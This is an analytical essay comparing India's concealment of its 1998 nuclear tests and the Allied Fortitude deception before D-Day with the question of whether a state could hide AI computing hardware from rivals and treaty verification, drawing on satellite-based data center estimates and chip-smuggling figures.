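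This would be decoying in Bell and Whaley's scheme. It would have suited its target well, since American officials told Fair that they regarded India's missiles as a more pressing problem than nuclear tests. But the evidence that it worked is weak. Jeremiah, who had access to the classified material, said that he "wouldn't give too much credence to that report." An administration official told Gertz, in *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*, that the United States had been watching Pokhran "fairly carefully and on a fairly regular basis." Satellites also photographed the site in the last hours before the tests. Chandipur may still have distracted a few analysts, but it does not seem to have diverted the satellites from Pokhran.

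### What Washington missed

That last photograph reached Washington at about midnight on Sunday, May 10, six hours before the explosions. It showed clear evidence of test preparations, according to CBS News' *How Did CIA Miss Nuclear Blasts?*, which cites the *Washington Post*. Because earlier pictures had looked routine, none of the analysts who tracked India's nuclear program was on duty, and they didn't see the evidence until they came to work on Monday. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, an analyst did notice suspicious activity and was waiting for someone to review his findings.

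Even those six hours came from a weather delay. The scientists had planned to fire at about 9 a.m. in India (11:30 p.m. in Washington), but the wind was blowing toward inhabited areas, so they waited until the afternoon. On the original schedule, the photograph would have arrived about half an hour after the explosion.

Jeremiah said only one analyst was regularly assigned to the task. His inquiry assigned ten analysts and three support staff to it for about five days, and they found signs in the existing material that "something might be going on." An outside expert told Diamond (1998) of the Associated Press that satellites routinely collected more pictures than anyone examined promptly.

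More analysts would still have had to overcome a strong assumption that India would not test. American officials believed that the BJP would behave like a Western party, which might drop a bold manifesto promise once in office. They also thought that India had too much to lose from economic sanctions and from spoiling a planned visit by Clinton. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, describes a CIA paper on the new government's problems and prospects, dated April 13, a few days after Vajpayee had approved the tests. The paper hardly mentioned nuclear weapons and suggested that no change of policy was imminent.

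Pakistan's prime minister warned Clinton in a letter on April 3 that India was going to test, according to a guest on ABC (1998). When a reporter raised Pakistan's warnings, Jeremiah replied that Pakistan had been issuing such warnings "since about 1974, I think." As in several of Whaley's cases, earlier false alarms had made a true report easy to dismiss.

### The Jeremiah inquiry

Tenet gave Jeremiah ten days to find out what had gone wrong. The report remained classified, but on June 2, 1998, Jeremiah described his main findings and recommendations to reporters.

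| Area | Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Officials assumed that Indian leaders would reason as they did | Consult outside experts, and challenge the accepted view when a country goes through a major political change |
| Collection | Agencies coordinated their sources poorly, and "rogue states" took priority | Direct the sources as one system, and let urgent issues in other countries compete for coverage |
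| Staff and training | Agencies collected far more pictures than their analysts could study | Give analysts more depth, training and better tools |
| Organization | Only the two most senior intelligence officials could enforce priorities across agencies | Appoint a manager with that authority |

Jeremiah also called American human intelligence "seriously limited" in general, without singling out India. Tenet accepted every recommendation.

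There was reason to doubt that this would be enough, because the United States had failed to foresee an Indian test before. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* recounts that an internal review after India's first test, in 1974, found "no sense of urgency" about discovering whether a test was coming. Richelson calls the official explanations of the two failures "strikingly similar." A January 1975 memo listed the need to make sure that interpreters examined the images analysts had requested, yet in 1998 Jeremiah was still describing pictures left "on the cutting room floor."

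### Indian skill or American inattention

When asked how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success, Jeremiah answered, "About equal." An unnamed official had blamed "complacency" in remarks to the *Washington Post* that *The Independent* repeated. Jeremiah thought the word was unfair because the agencies had reported a good deal on India's nuclear program, although they had looked for the signs they expected.

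The signs Jeremiah's team found are the best evidence that the Americans were inattentive. They are not conclusive, because the team already knew that a test had taken place, and where and when to look. Jeremiah said the same signs would have been much more telling if the site had not had a long history of activity.

When Pakistan tested later that month, a Pentagon spokesman said the United States had monitored the preparations "very, very closely," in a May 28 briefing reproduced in the Nautilus Institute's *Pentagon Spokesman Daily Briefing May 28* (1998). American intelligence could evidently follow such work in South Asia when officials expected a test. But the spokesman added that Pakistan had not tried to deceive anyone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the failure to detect India's preparations was due to American inattention and how much to Indian concealment.

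India's preparations in 1995 are a better guide. India had not yet learned what to hide, and the Americans, who were watching intently, saw the activity but could not tell from the pictures whether Rao would order a test. Watching as closely in 1998 would probably have revealed activity at Pokhran, and with Vajpayee in power that should have been enough for a warning. It would not have revealed his decision, which only a handful of people knew.

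How much India gained from the concealment is also uncertain. Jeremiah did not think a warning would have let Washington prevent the tests, and many of the officials Fair interviewed agreed. If they were right, the concealment spared a fragile new coalition several weeks of American pressure, but India would have tested anyway.

### What the concealment depended on

India had finished the most conspicuous work long before the 1998 tests. The two deep shafts dated from the early 1980s, and the engineers put the smallest devices in dry wells that villagers had abandoned. If India had needed to sink a 600-foot shaft in 1998, it would have had to hide hoists, pumps and heaps of rock for many months. A state that needed a large new AI data center would not have this advantage, unless it could take over an existing data center that already had an innocent purpose.

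The remaining work took only 52 days, from Vajpayee's instruction to get ready to the first explosions. The Nuclear Weapon Archive says the devices left Mumbai on May 1, while Chand dates their move to May 7 or 8. The engineers lowered the first three into their shafts in the last day before the tests. In such a short period, a single overworked analyst could easily miss a small change, and a second source had little time to confirm a suspicion.

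India also knew what kind of surveillance it had to evade. Clark thinks the United States relied mainly on satellite images for warning, and India had seen one of those images. A member of India's Space Commission told The Week (*How India outwitted US spy satellites*, 1998) that the essentials were "utmost secrecy" and "minimal activity" at the site. These precautions worked against cameras that passed overhead on predictable orbits, but they would have been much less useful against an informant in Vajpayee's office or a rival that could learn about the project from suppliers' sales records.

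India had to keep the secret only until the explosion, which seismic stations around the world would detect. It wanted other states to know that it had nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to keep hiding them. Vajpayee announced the tests himself at a hurriedly arranged press conference the same day.

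## How much AI hardware a state could hide

The largest AI data centers are far too big to hide. According to Epoch AI's figures from late November 2026, Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, can draw 1,246 megawatts for its computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, is second at 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. These figures go out of date quickly. Early that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle.

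A centralized national project could be larger still. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers one that needs 7.4 gigawatts, about nine times San Diego's average demand, and concludes that the United States could supply the power without much trouble. But a project that size would be hard to hide, so a covert one would have to be much smaller than the biggest open ones.

### Estimating capacity from cooling

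A data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. When analysts know which chips a site has and how many, they instead multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip. This method is more reliable, but the information is harder to get.

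Epoch AI reports that its estimates of a site's computing power supply fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Estimates based on cooling alone are rougher. Epoch's researchers told TechSpot that these can vary by up to a factor of two, depending on fan speed.

Construction reveals a data center earlier than cooling does. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to date each stage of its construction. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, after an official ceremony. The first building was structurally complete by February 2025 and running by June, 20 months after the clearing began. Two more were running by August 2026, and Epoch expects a fourth to start running in December.

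The images also show whether a finished building is in use. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites clues including what looks like water vapor above a cooling tower and colored "ghosts" around the fans. A satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, so only a spinning fan leaves a colored smear. Epoch also noted cars parked outside one building.

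The three zones of the Horinger campus contain nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the north have far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye conclude that the northern buildings probably don't house powerful AI chips, since modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. This weakens the cover story about tax and health records in the earlier example, because a records center would explain the guards and the dedicated power line but would not need so much cooling.

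### From power to chips

The step from a site's power to its computing capacity depends more heavily on assumptions. It amounts to

$$C = P \times u \times e,$$

where $P$ is the power that the cooling can support, $u$ is the share of the server racks in use, and $e$ is the number of H100-equivalents that each megawatt supports.

At Horinger, the cooling on the four completed buildings could support 286 megawatts, including about 224 at the three that are running. Epoch AI multiplies the 224 by 0.76, the reported occupancy rate for racks in the surrounding district, to get 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye then assume that Huawei filled the racks with its own Ascend chips about four months after the chips were sold. That gives 105,000 of the newer 910C model, each with roughly three-quarters of the processing power of an H100, and 8,000 of the older 910B. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents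 (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 476 per megawatt.

Satellite images can't show either of the last two inputs. The occupancy rate is a reported figure, which a government could misstate. The efficiency depends on the chips, and Colossus 2 gets almost 1,200 H100-equivalents from each megawatt. If Huawei's three buildings were full of chips that efficient, they would hold about 265,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the estimate, and could look the same from above. There is no sign of this at Horinger, and Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips. An assumption about which chips are installed would be weaker at a site whose owner buys from any willing seller. Even among open American sites, power is an imperfect guide to compute. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about a fifth less compute.

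Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. With the later figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, the share is closer to 5.5%. After a broad search of Chinese sites, they found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China probably doesn't have enough Huawei chips to fill a secret site as large as Colossus 2. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, which together come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 has. China couldn't soon make up the difference with secret production either, because Huawei's output is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A state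 that can't make enough chips for a hidden site has to get them from suppliers who keep records.

### Sites that nobody has counted

Public researchers have located less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that its database covered 44% of the total in September 2026, at 86 sites. Ten months earlier, the share was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The share nearly tripled because Epoch expanded its search, which suggests that most of the remainder has not been counted, rather than deliberately hidden. Epoch concentrates on sites of 100 megawatts or more, with a lower threshold outside the United States, and says smaller sites are harder to find.

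Chinese data centers are especially poorly documented. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differed by a factor of 15. Their own count, which is not limited to AI, found more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. They give ordinary reasons for the confusion: the biggest tenant doesn't file accounts with American regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the sources are in Chinese.

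Researchers also rely on evidence that is easier to get in an open country. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, satellite images may not show who owns or uses the chips in a building, and a few cooling methods leave no clear trace outside. Building permits can settle some of these points, and drones with thermal cameras can show whether a site is running, but a researcher is unlikely to be able to fly a drone over a Chinese military base. A rival's intelligence agencies would have better satellites, intercepts and agents, so Epoch's 44% is a poor guide to what Washington knows. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only a "hope that the U.S. secretly maintains a credible estimate."

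One case suggests that the American government sometimes misses information available to it. In 2025 Bloomberg News reported plans for 39 data centers in the western Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that American law barred from export to China. The developers openly stated in their permit documents which chips they planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Yet nobody familiar with the American government's investigations told Bloomberg that they had known about the construction, as TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China* reports.

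Those people also doubted that any smuggling network could bring 100,000 advanced chips together in one place, and Nvidia pointed out that a web page is not a working data center. They may well have been right, since local officials were courting investors with cheap electricity, which gave developers a reason to promise more than they could build. However, people could check the plans only if they already knew about them.

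Where many ordinary data centers are being built, a secret one is harder to find because another project would not look odd. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) cites a local report that counted nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects in a single industrial zone. One campus there had completed its first 120 megawatts within a year.

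Suppose that one of 1,000 data centers in a country is a covert AI site posing as an ordinary one. An analyst has a test, based on cooling and power, that correctly flags a covert site 90% of the time and wrongly flags an ordinary site 5% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) The test will flag about 50 innocent sites, so the probability that any particular flagged site is the covert one is

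$$\frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 999} \approx 1.8\%.$$

A likelihood ratio of 18 is strong evidence, but the starting odds were 1 to 999, so a site that tests positive is still probably not the right one. The test is valuable because it cuts 1,000 candidates to about 50, but it can't identify the site without a second source, such as sales records or an informant. The test also assumes that the project occupies one large building. Spreading training over many small sites would weaken the signatures of construction, power and cooling.

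### The smuggled chips

AI chips can be traced from the factory onwards, but smuggling shows that many can go untracked. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled.

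Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch therefore estimated the total twice, once from evidence of chips leaving the supply chain and once from evidence of chips reaching buyers.

The first estimate draws on allegations from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's check of its sites found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

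Epoch then allowed for smuggling that nobody had detected. In simplified form, if $A$ is the amount that investigators have found and that really arrived, and $d$ is the share of all smuggling that they find, the total is

$$T = \frac{A}{d}.$$

Suppose investigators have found smuggled chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s. If they find 80% of smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they find 25%, it is 600,000, and if they find 10%, it is 1.5 million. Epoch's median estimate of the detection rate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper figure as 60%. Epoch based the estimate partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had no closer comparison. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate from diverted chips, and more satellite images would do little to reduce it.

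The second estimate starts from the number of sellers in China, where selling the chips is legal and vendors need to find customers. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* each found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips sold per seller each year, and raised the upper limit for a few months in 2025 when the trade was busiest. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

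Two other estimates are similar. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. A ChinaTalk analyst later extended that work through 2025.

| Smuggled through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diverted chips | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
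| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are not independent channels in Jones's sense. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS. Epoch's own two estimates also share some cases, and averaging them narrowed the range, probably by more than the evidence justifies. Still, the alleged cases alone are so big that only a very large error could reduce the total to something trivial.

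Public trade records capture much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses such records, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth a total of about $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The Supermicro case alone involves nearly 200 times as much money. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

Analysts can therefore know that a hidden stock exists, and roughly how big it is, without knowing where it is. Epoch inferred its median estimate, equivalent to eight sites the size of Horinger, from court papers, gaps in inventories and market behavior, none of which shows where the chips are. Some may be in buildings that researchers have already photographed and recorded as holding other hardware.

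Most of the people involved seem to have been traders hiding their business from American export officials, and their customers included an electrical appliance company, so their trade is not evidence of a secret Chinese state program. But a government that wanted chips its rivals had not counted would find many already in the country.

### What a prepared state could keep back

The AI Futures Project, a group of American forecasters, has estimated how much compute China could hide if it planned to cheat on an agreement. The estimate is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario the group published in July 2026 and describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. They take control of the supply of new chips, locate all the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can audit.

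Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan's text, explains how the two governments would find the chips. Most are in data centers too large to miss, and the governments would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The group expects these methods to locate about 98.5% of the chips.

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* has a supplement on covert projects, which considers a Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. A reader discussing a follow-up post on further research quotes the supplement's estimate, made with 80% confidence, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation." The same discussion mentions a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that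 the US detects the project.

These percentages are small, but the scenario's total is enormous. It has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The branch of the story in which China cheats gives the covert project about 500,000:

$$\frac{500{,}000}{200{,}000{,}000} = 0.25\%.$$

That is about six times what Horinger has now and, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, five times what the leading data centers had in mid-2024. These comparisons don't show whether such a project could achieve much while the open ones were 400 times larger.

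This analysis depends on an agreement that does not exist. No treaty gives American inspectors access to Chinese data centers, and nobody has a complete list of existing chips. The quoted estimate applies only "under competent US execution" of the group's policies, and Astral Codex Ten explains that in the scenario America "makes only good choices" while other countries pursue their own interests. The estimate also assumes that China carries out the diversion competently. The group says that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

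The smuggling figures give a rough idea of how much the assumption about enforcement matters. Epoch's median estimate puts the chips smuggled through 2025 at 3% of the world's compute, more than twice the top of the AI Futures range, even though the United States was already trying to enforce export controls. The comparison is loose because many separate buyers hold those chips, and a government would have to gather them before using them in a single project. Their share would also shrink as total compute grew. The same 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.33% of the scenario's total in 2029.

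Hiding is also easier if a state only has to avoid leaving "unambiguous evidence." In the earlier example of the guarded data center, the rival ended up 67% sure that it was looking at a covert project, which is a serious suspicion but not unambiguous evidence. A state could therefore stay within the AI Futures range even if its rival was fairly confident that it was cheating.

Inspections of known sites would not reveal hardware hidden elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones, and lists satellite images only as a supplement to its main methods. Half of those methods rely on security features built into chips or on devices attached to chips, which can't provide information about chips that inspectors have never found. The others are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence.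 Their success is hard to predict because it depends partly on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

### Compared with Pokhran

Indian engineers could return their equipment to its parking places by dawn, but a data center's cooling towers stay in place and have to run for as long as the computers do, so gaps between satellite passes would help little. Knowing the rival's methods would also help less than it helped India, because the state would still have to get rid of the heat. Those methods are now easier to learn. India worked out what to hide after an ambassador showed one official a photograph, whereas anyone can read how Epoch estimates power from cooling equipment, although the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

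A stock of chips acquired before anyone starts counting is the nearest equivalent to India's old test shafts, which is why the year's head start matters in the AI Futures estimate. But India's own army dug those shafts, while China's most powerful chips come from foreign companies that know how many they made and, in most cases, who bought them.

An AI project would be easier to hide than India's nuclear tests in one respect, because its location would be harder to find. American analysts knew exactly where India would test but failed to look closely enough at the right moment. In China, they would start with an estimate that several hundred thousand H100-equivalents were unaccounted for, and they would have more than 1,000 data centers to search.

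## Planting a false picture: the Allies before D-Day

By the spring of 1944 southern England held so many troops and ships that the Allies could not hide that they were preparing an invasion. They could only hope to mislead Germany about where and when they would land in France, and about whether the first landing was the main one. Operation Bodyguard, their overall deception plan, threatened Scandinavia, Italy, the eastern Mediterranean and several stretches of the French coast, to keep German divisions spread among them. Its largest part was Operation Fortitude. Fortitude North threatened Norway, and Fortitude South threatened the Pas de Calais, where the English Channel is narrowest. The real landing was planned for Normandy, farther west.

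Daniel and colleagues classify many of Bodyguard's threats as ambiguity-increasing deception, which aimed to confuse the Germans. They classify Fortitude South as mostly misleading deception, which aimed to convince the Germans of one falsehood. On a scale from the first kind to the second, they place Fortitude South about three-quarters of the way along just before D-Day.

### A story with room for the real landing

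The Allies had 37 divisions for the invasion, and Germany had 58 or 59 in western Europe. Ships could land only a few divisions at a time, so the greatest danger to the Allies came in the weeks after the landing, when German reserves might reach Normandy faster than Allied reinforcements.

Under the first version of the plan, from January 1944, the Allies would pretend that the invasion would strike Calais in July, and use six imaginary divisions to keep up the threat after the real landing. Colonel David Strangeways, who ran deception for General Montgomery, the commander of the landing forces, thought this might backfire. If the Germans believed that Calais was safe for several more weeks, they would have time to crush the landing in Normandy and return. In late February he tore up a copy of the plan at a meeting and announced that he would rewrite it.

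In Strangeways's version, the main Allied force was the First United States Army Group, which was supposedly waiting in southeast England under George Patton, a general the Germans rated highly. The group already existed on paper for administrative purposes, and the Germans had picked up its name from radio traffic. Strangeways filled it with real and fictional units. It would supposedly attack Calais some weeks after a diversionary landing elsewhere, so the Normandy landing would look like the diversion.

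### Germany's spies in Britain

The story reached Germany mainly through spies whom the Germans believed to be their own. *Operation Fortitude* (Tavares, 2001) recounts that Germany sent 21 agents to Britain before its planned invasion in 1940. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the last killed himself. New arrivals had orders to contact an agent already in Britain, and MI5, the British security service, controlled all of those agents. It turned captured spies into double agents, who kept reporting to Germany under British direction. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, or "double cross", decided which true facts the agents could safely pass on. It spent years building their credibility for one large deception.

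The most famous of the double agents was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo. He began on his own, persuading the Germans that he was spying in England when he was actually in Lisbon with a map, a guidebook and a few reference works. He invented 39 reports in nine months. One described a convoy to Malta that did not exist, and the British learned from decrypted messages that German submarines were preparing to intercept it. MI5 then brought him to London, where his network grew to 27 imaginary sub-agents. If a report turned out to be false, Garbo could blame a sub-agent, and MI5 could invent a fatal illness for that sub-agent.

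The double agents reported details such as shoulder badges and vehicle markings rather than an invasion plan, which would have looked too convenient. German analysts used these details to work out the Allied order of battle, the list of units and their locations. The agents described south-central England fairly accurately, played down the troops in the southwest, and reported mostly fictional units in the southeast.

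### One army corps on its way to a German map

The Allied deception plan falsely placed the US VIII Corps around Dover and Folkestone, opposite Calais, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Dummy landing craft*. On May 13, Foreign Armies West, the German army's intelligence section for Britain and America, reported that a "reasonably reliable source" had identified the corps in southeast England, probably near Folkestone. It inferred that one or two other American formations were nearby. On May 29 it added the US 83rd Infantry Division, which an agent had reported between Dover and Deal. *The Campaign in North-West Europe* (1951), by the Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section, reproduces these reports from captured papers.

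By June 5 the section counted about 75 major Allied formations, with about 60 in southern England, ten in central England and five or six in Scotland. That was roughly twice the 37 divisions the Allies actually had.

Some German evidence pointed away from Calais. In late May, German intelligence calculated that the landing craft seen between Portsmouth and Falmouth, on the western half of the south coast, could carry about ten divisions. It saw only a small increase in craft at Folkestone and Dover. Foreign Armies West called for special alertness in the middle and western Channel but still thought the landing could come anywhere from the Scheldt, in the Netherlands, to Brittany.

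Other commanders saw what they expected to see. Allied aircraft were bombing the coast between Dunkirk and Dieppe and the bridges over the Seine. On June 5, Field Marshal Rommel's army group reported that the bombing confirmed "the previously assumed focal point of the major landing", north of the Seine. His superior, Field Marshal Rundstedt, saw no immediate prospect of an invasion, and Rommel left that day for his home in Germany.

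The Allies also imitated the army group's radio traffic and put out dummy landing craft of wood and canvas, some of which overturned in the wind. At Dover they built a fake oil terminal, which King George VI inspected. *Fortitude South*, an account on the Federation of American Scientists' website, gives radio deception a major role in the plan. But Roger Hesketh, who served on the deception staff and later wrote its history, found no evidence that either the radio traffic or the dummies contributed to the result. The Germans may not have been listening to the false traffic.

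### Where the German divisions were

Before D-Day, Fortitude South had mixed results. From late April, Hitler insisted on strengthening Normandy, though Rundstedt's headquarters resisted. The 21st Panzer Division had reached Caen, close to the future British beaches, by May 6. Ten days later, the 91st Airlanding Division was in place near Carentan, in the future American sector. Nobody has fully explained Hitler's concern, though the Army Headquarters Historical Section suspects a spy's report. On June 6, the Seventh Army, which held Normandy and Brittany, had three armored divisions in its area, as many as the Fifteenth Army, which held the coast around Calais.

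Hitler's worry about Normandy was compatible with the Allied story. On May 6 his headquarters told Rundstedt's that the Cotentin peninsula in western Normandy would be the enemy's *first* target. A German commander could expect a landing there and still believe that a larger one would follow at Calais.

The deception worked better after the landing. The dates below for the two armored divisions come from *Operation FORTITUDE (D-Day Deception)*, a forum post by Tidewater that summarizes an article by Craig Bickell.

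| German force near Calais | Movement after June 6 |
|---|---|
| 1st SS Panzer Division | Hitler released it on June 8, stopped it on June 10 and released it again on June 17; it arrived about June 25 |
| 116th Panzer Division | Released on July 18 |
| Infantry of the Fifteenth Army | A few divisions moved earlier; the main movement began on July 27 |

The second part of the Army Headquarters Historical Section's *The Campaign in North-West Europe* reports that on June 19, July 3 and July 10, Rommel's army group still expected a second landing. The army group thought one less likely by July 21 and had stopped expecting it by July 27, seven weeks after D-Day.

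### Reading the enemy's replies

The British could check whether the Germans believed the story because they were reading German coded messages (Ultra). Tavares calls this a "closed loop". The British controlled what German agents sent from Britain, then read how German officers passed it on and interpreted it. Few deceivers have had such good feedback, and Godson and Wirtz count feedback among the requirements for a successful campaign.

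The Allies also read Japanese diplomatic messages. On June 1 they had a decrypted report from the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who had recently spoken with Hitler. Hitler expected diversions in Norway, Denmark and parts of France, followed by a full attack across the Strait of Dover. The Allies therefore knew five days before the landing that Hitler, who controlled Germany's armored reserves, believed roughly what they wanted him to believe.

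The planners gave up leaking information through diplomats because the results were unreliable. After D-Day, they had to explain why units from Patton's army group were appearing in Normandy. Their new story was that the beachhead was in trouble, so Eisenhower had borrowed some of Patton's divisions and was replacing them with new ones from America. When Patton turned up in France, the Allies spread a rumor that he had lost his army group after refusing to hand over troops to Montgomery.

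Feedback could also mislead the Allies. Ultra showed that German troops were staying in Norway, and the planners took this as proof that Fortitude North was working. *FM 90-2*, the US Army's manual on battlefield deception, calls that conclusion completely wrong, because Hitler regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny" and would have kept the troops there anyway. Daniel and colleagues give the false threats at least some of the credit for keeping them there. The decrypts could not settle the question because they did not show what the Germans would have done without the deception.

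### A belief the Germans already held

German commanders expected an attack near Calais before the Allies had finished planning Fortitude. On October 28, 1943, Rundstedt explained that he thought the Channel front the most important because the crossing was shortest there, the German border was close, and English airfields and supply bases were nearby. Six days later, in Directive 51, Hitler predicted that the decisive battle would take place around the launch sites for Germany's new long-range weapons, because the Allies would have to capture them. In December, Rundstedt wrote that he had "no doubts" that the main attack would come on either side of the mouth of the Somme, in the Fifteenth Army's sector.

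The Allies learned of this belief through Ultra and built the plan around it, following what American analysts later called Magruder's principle. Most deceivers seem to do the same. The US Army manual cites a set of 131 historical cases, in 110 of which (84%) the deception exploited something the target already believed.

But expecting an attack at Calais was not enough to keep divisions there once a huge army had landed in Normandy. An example with invented numbers shows why the false order of battle mattered. Suppose that before D-Day a German analyst gives odds of 4 to 1 that the main attack will come at Calais. He then sees a large force land in Normandy. If Normandy is the main attack, he is certain to see this. If it is only a diversion, the chance of seeing so large a force depends on how many divisions the Allies have. With 37 they could hardly spare that many, so he puts the chance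 at 5%. With 75 he puts it at 60%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the main attack is still to come:

| Odds on Calais before the landing | Divisions he thinks the Allies have | Probability that the main attack is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 37 | 17% |
| 4 to 1 | 75 | 71% |
| 1 to 4 | 75 | 13% |

In this example, the analyst keeps waiting for an attack at Calais only if he already expected one there and greatly overestimates the size of the Allied army. The imaginary divisions make the real landing much weaker evidence against an attack at Calais, just as a good cover story weakens the evidence from a suspicious building.

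### How much did Fortitude cause?

Tavares considers the plan "near perfect" and its execution almost flawless. Mary Kathryn Barbier, in a book that HistoryNet summarizes, argues that historians have exaggerated the plan's importance. The Germans expected Calais from the start, so Garbo could at most have reinforced their belief. Allied bombing had also damaged the French transport network so badly that the Fifteenth Army could not have reached Normandy quickly even if ordered to.

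The bombing was severe. The Germans lost 500 locomotives in the west between May 20 and 28 alone. The 1st SS Panzer Division provides a rough way to separate the two effects. It arrived about 17 days after Hitler first released it. He did not release it for good until the ninth day, and the journey took most of the remaining eight. Bombing can explain the slow journey, but not why Hitler stopped the division on June 10 or why the 116th Panzer Division had no orders to leave until July 18.

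It is harder to tell whether the double agents caused those decisions. On the night of June 8, Brutus, a Polish officer working for the British as a double agent, reported that Patton had said it was time to begin operations around Calais. Tidewater connects this message with Hitler's change of mind two days later. Garbo also sent a message on June 8, and popular accounts usually give him the credit. But Hitler already expected a second landing, so he might have stopped the division without hearing from either agent.

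The Germans may also have partly inflated the count of Allied divisions themselves. Tidewater describes a feud in which the Nazi security service halved army intelligence's estimates before they reached Hitler, to justify sending troops to Russia, and army intelligence responded by doubling the estimates beforehand. If so, the Allies were inventing divisions while German analysts were looking for extra ones to report. The story is secondhand, but the CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies*, a review of a popular history of the deception, also interprets the case of Colonel von Roenne, who ran Foreign Armies West, as involving self-deception.

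Rundstedt's report of October 1943 is better evidence. He wrote that the Allies had as many divisions in England ready to attack as he had in the whole of the west, where Germany had 46 at the end of 1942. If his force was still about that size, then even before Fortitude began he was crediting the Allies with more divisions than they would have the following June. An earlier deception may partly explain this, since the Allies had already invented an army in Scotland in 1943.

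Fortitude's most plausible achievement was therefore to keep the Germans expecting a Calais landing and overcounting Allied divisions after June 6, though it probably caused neither error. Without it, German analysts might have noticed by late June that the Allies were running out of divisions for a second invasion. If so, the deception delayed several German divisions by some weeks, which is less than is popularly claimed but still valuable to an army trying to break out of a beachhead.

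### Advantages the Allies had

Britain controlled every German agent in the country. A single spy still loyal to Germany could have reported from Kent that Patton's camps were mostly empty, giving German officers reason to doubt Garbo and Brutus as well. A government misleading rivals about its AI would not have this control over its rivals' sources.

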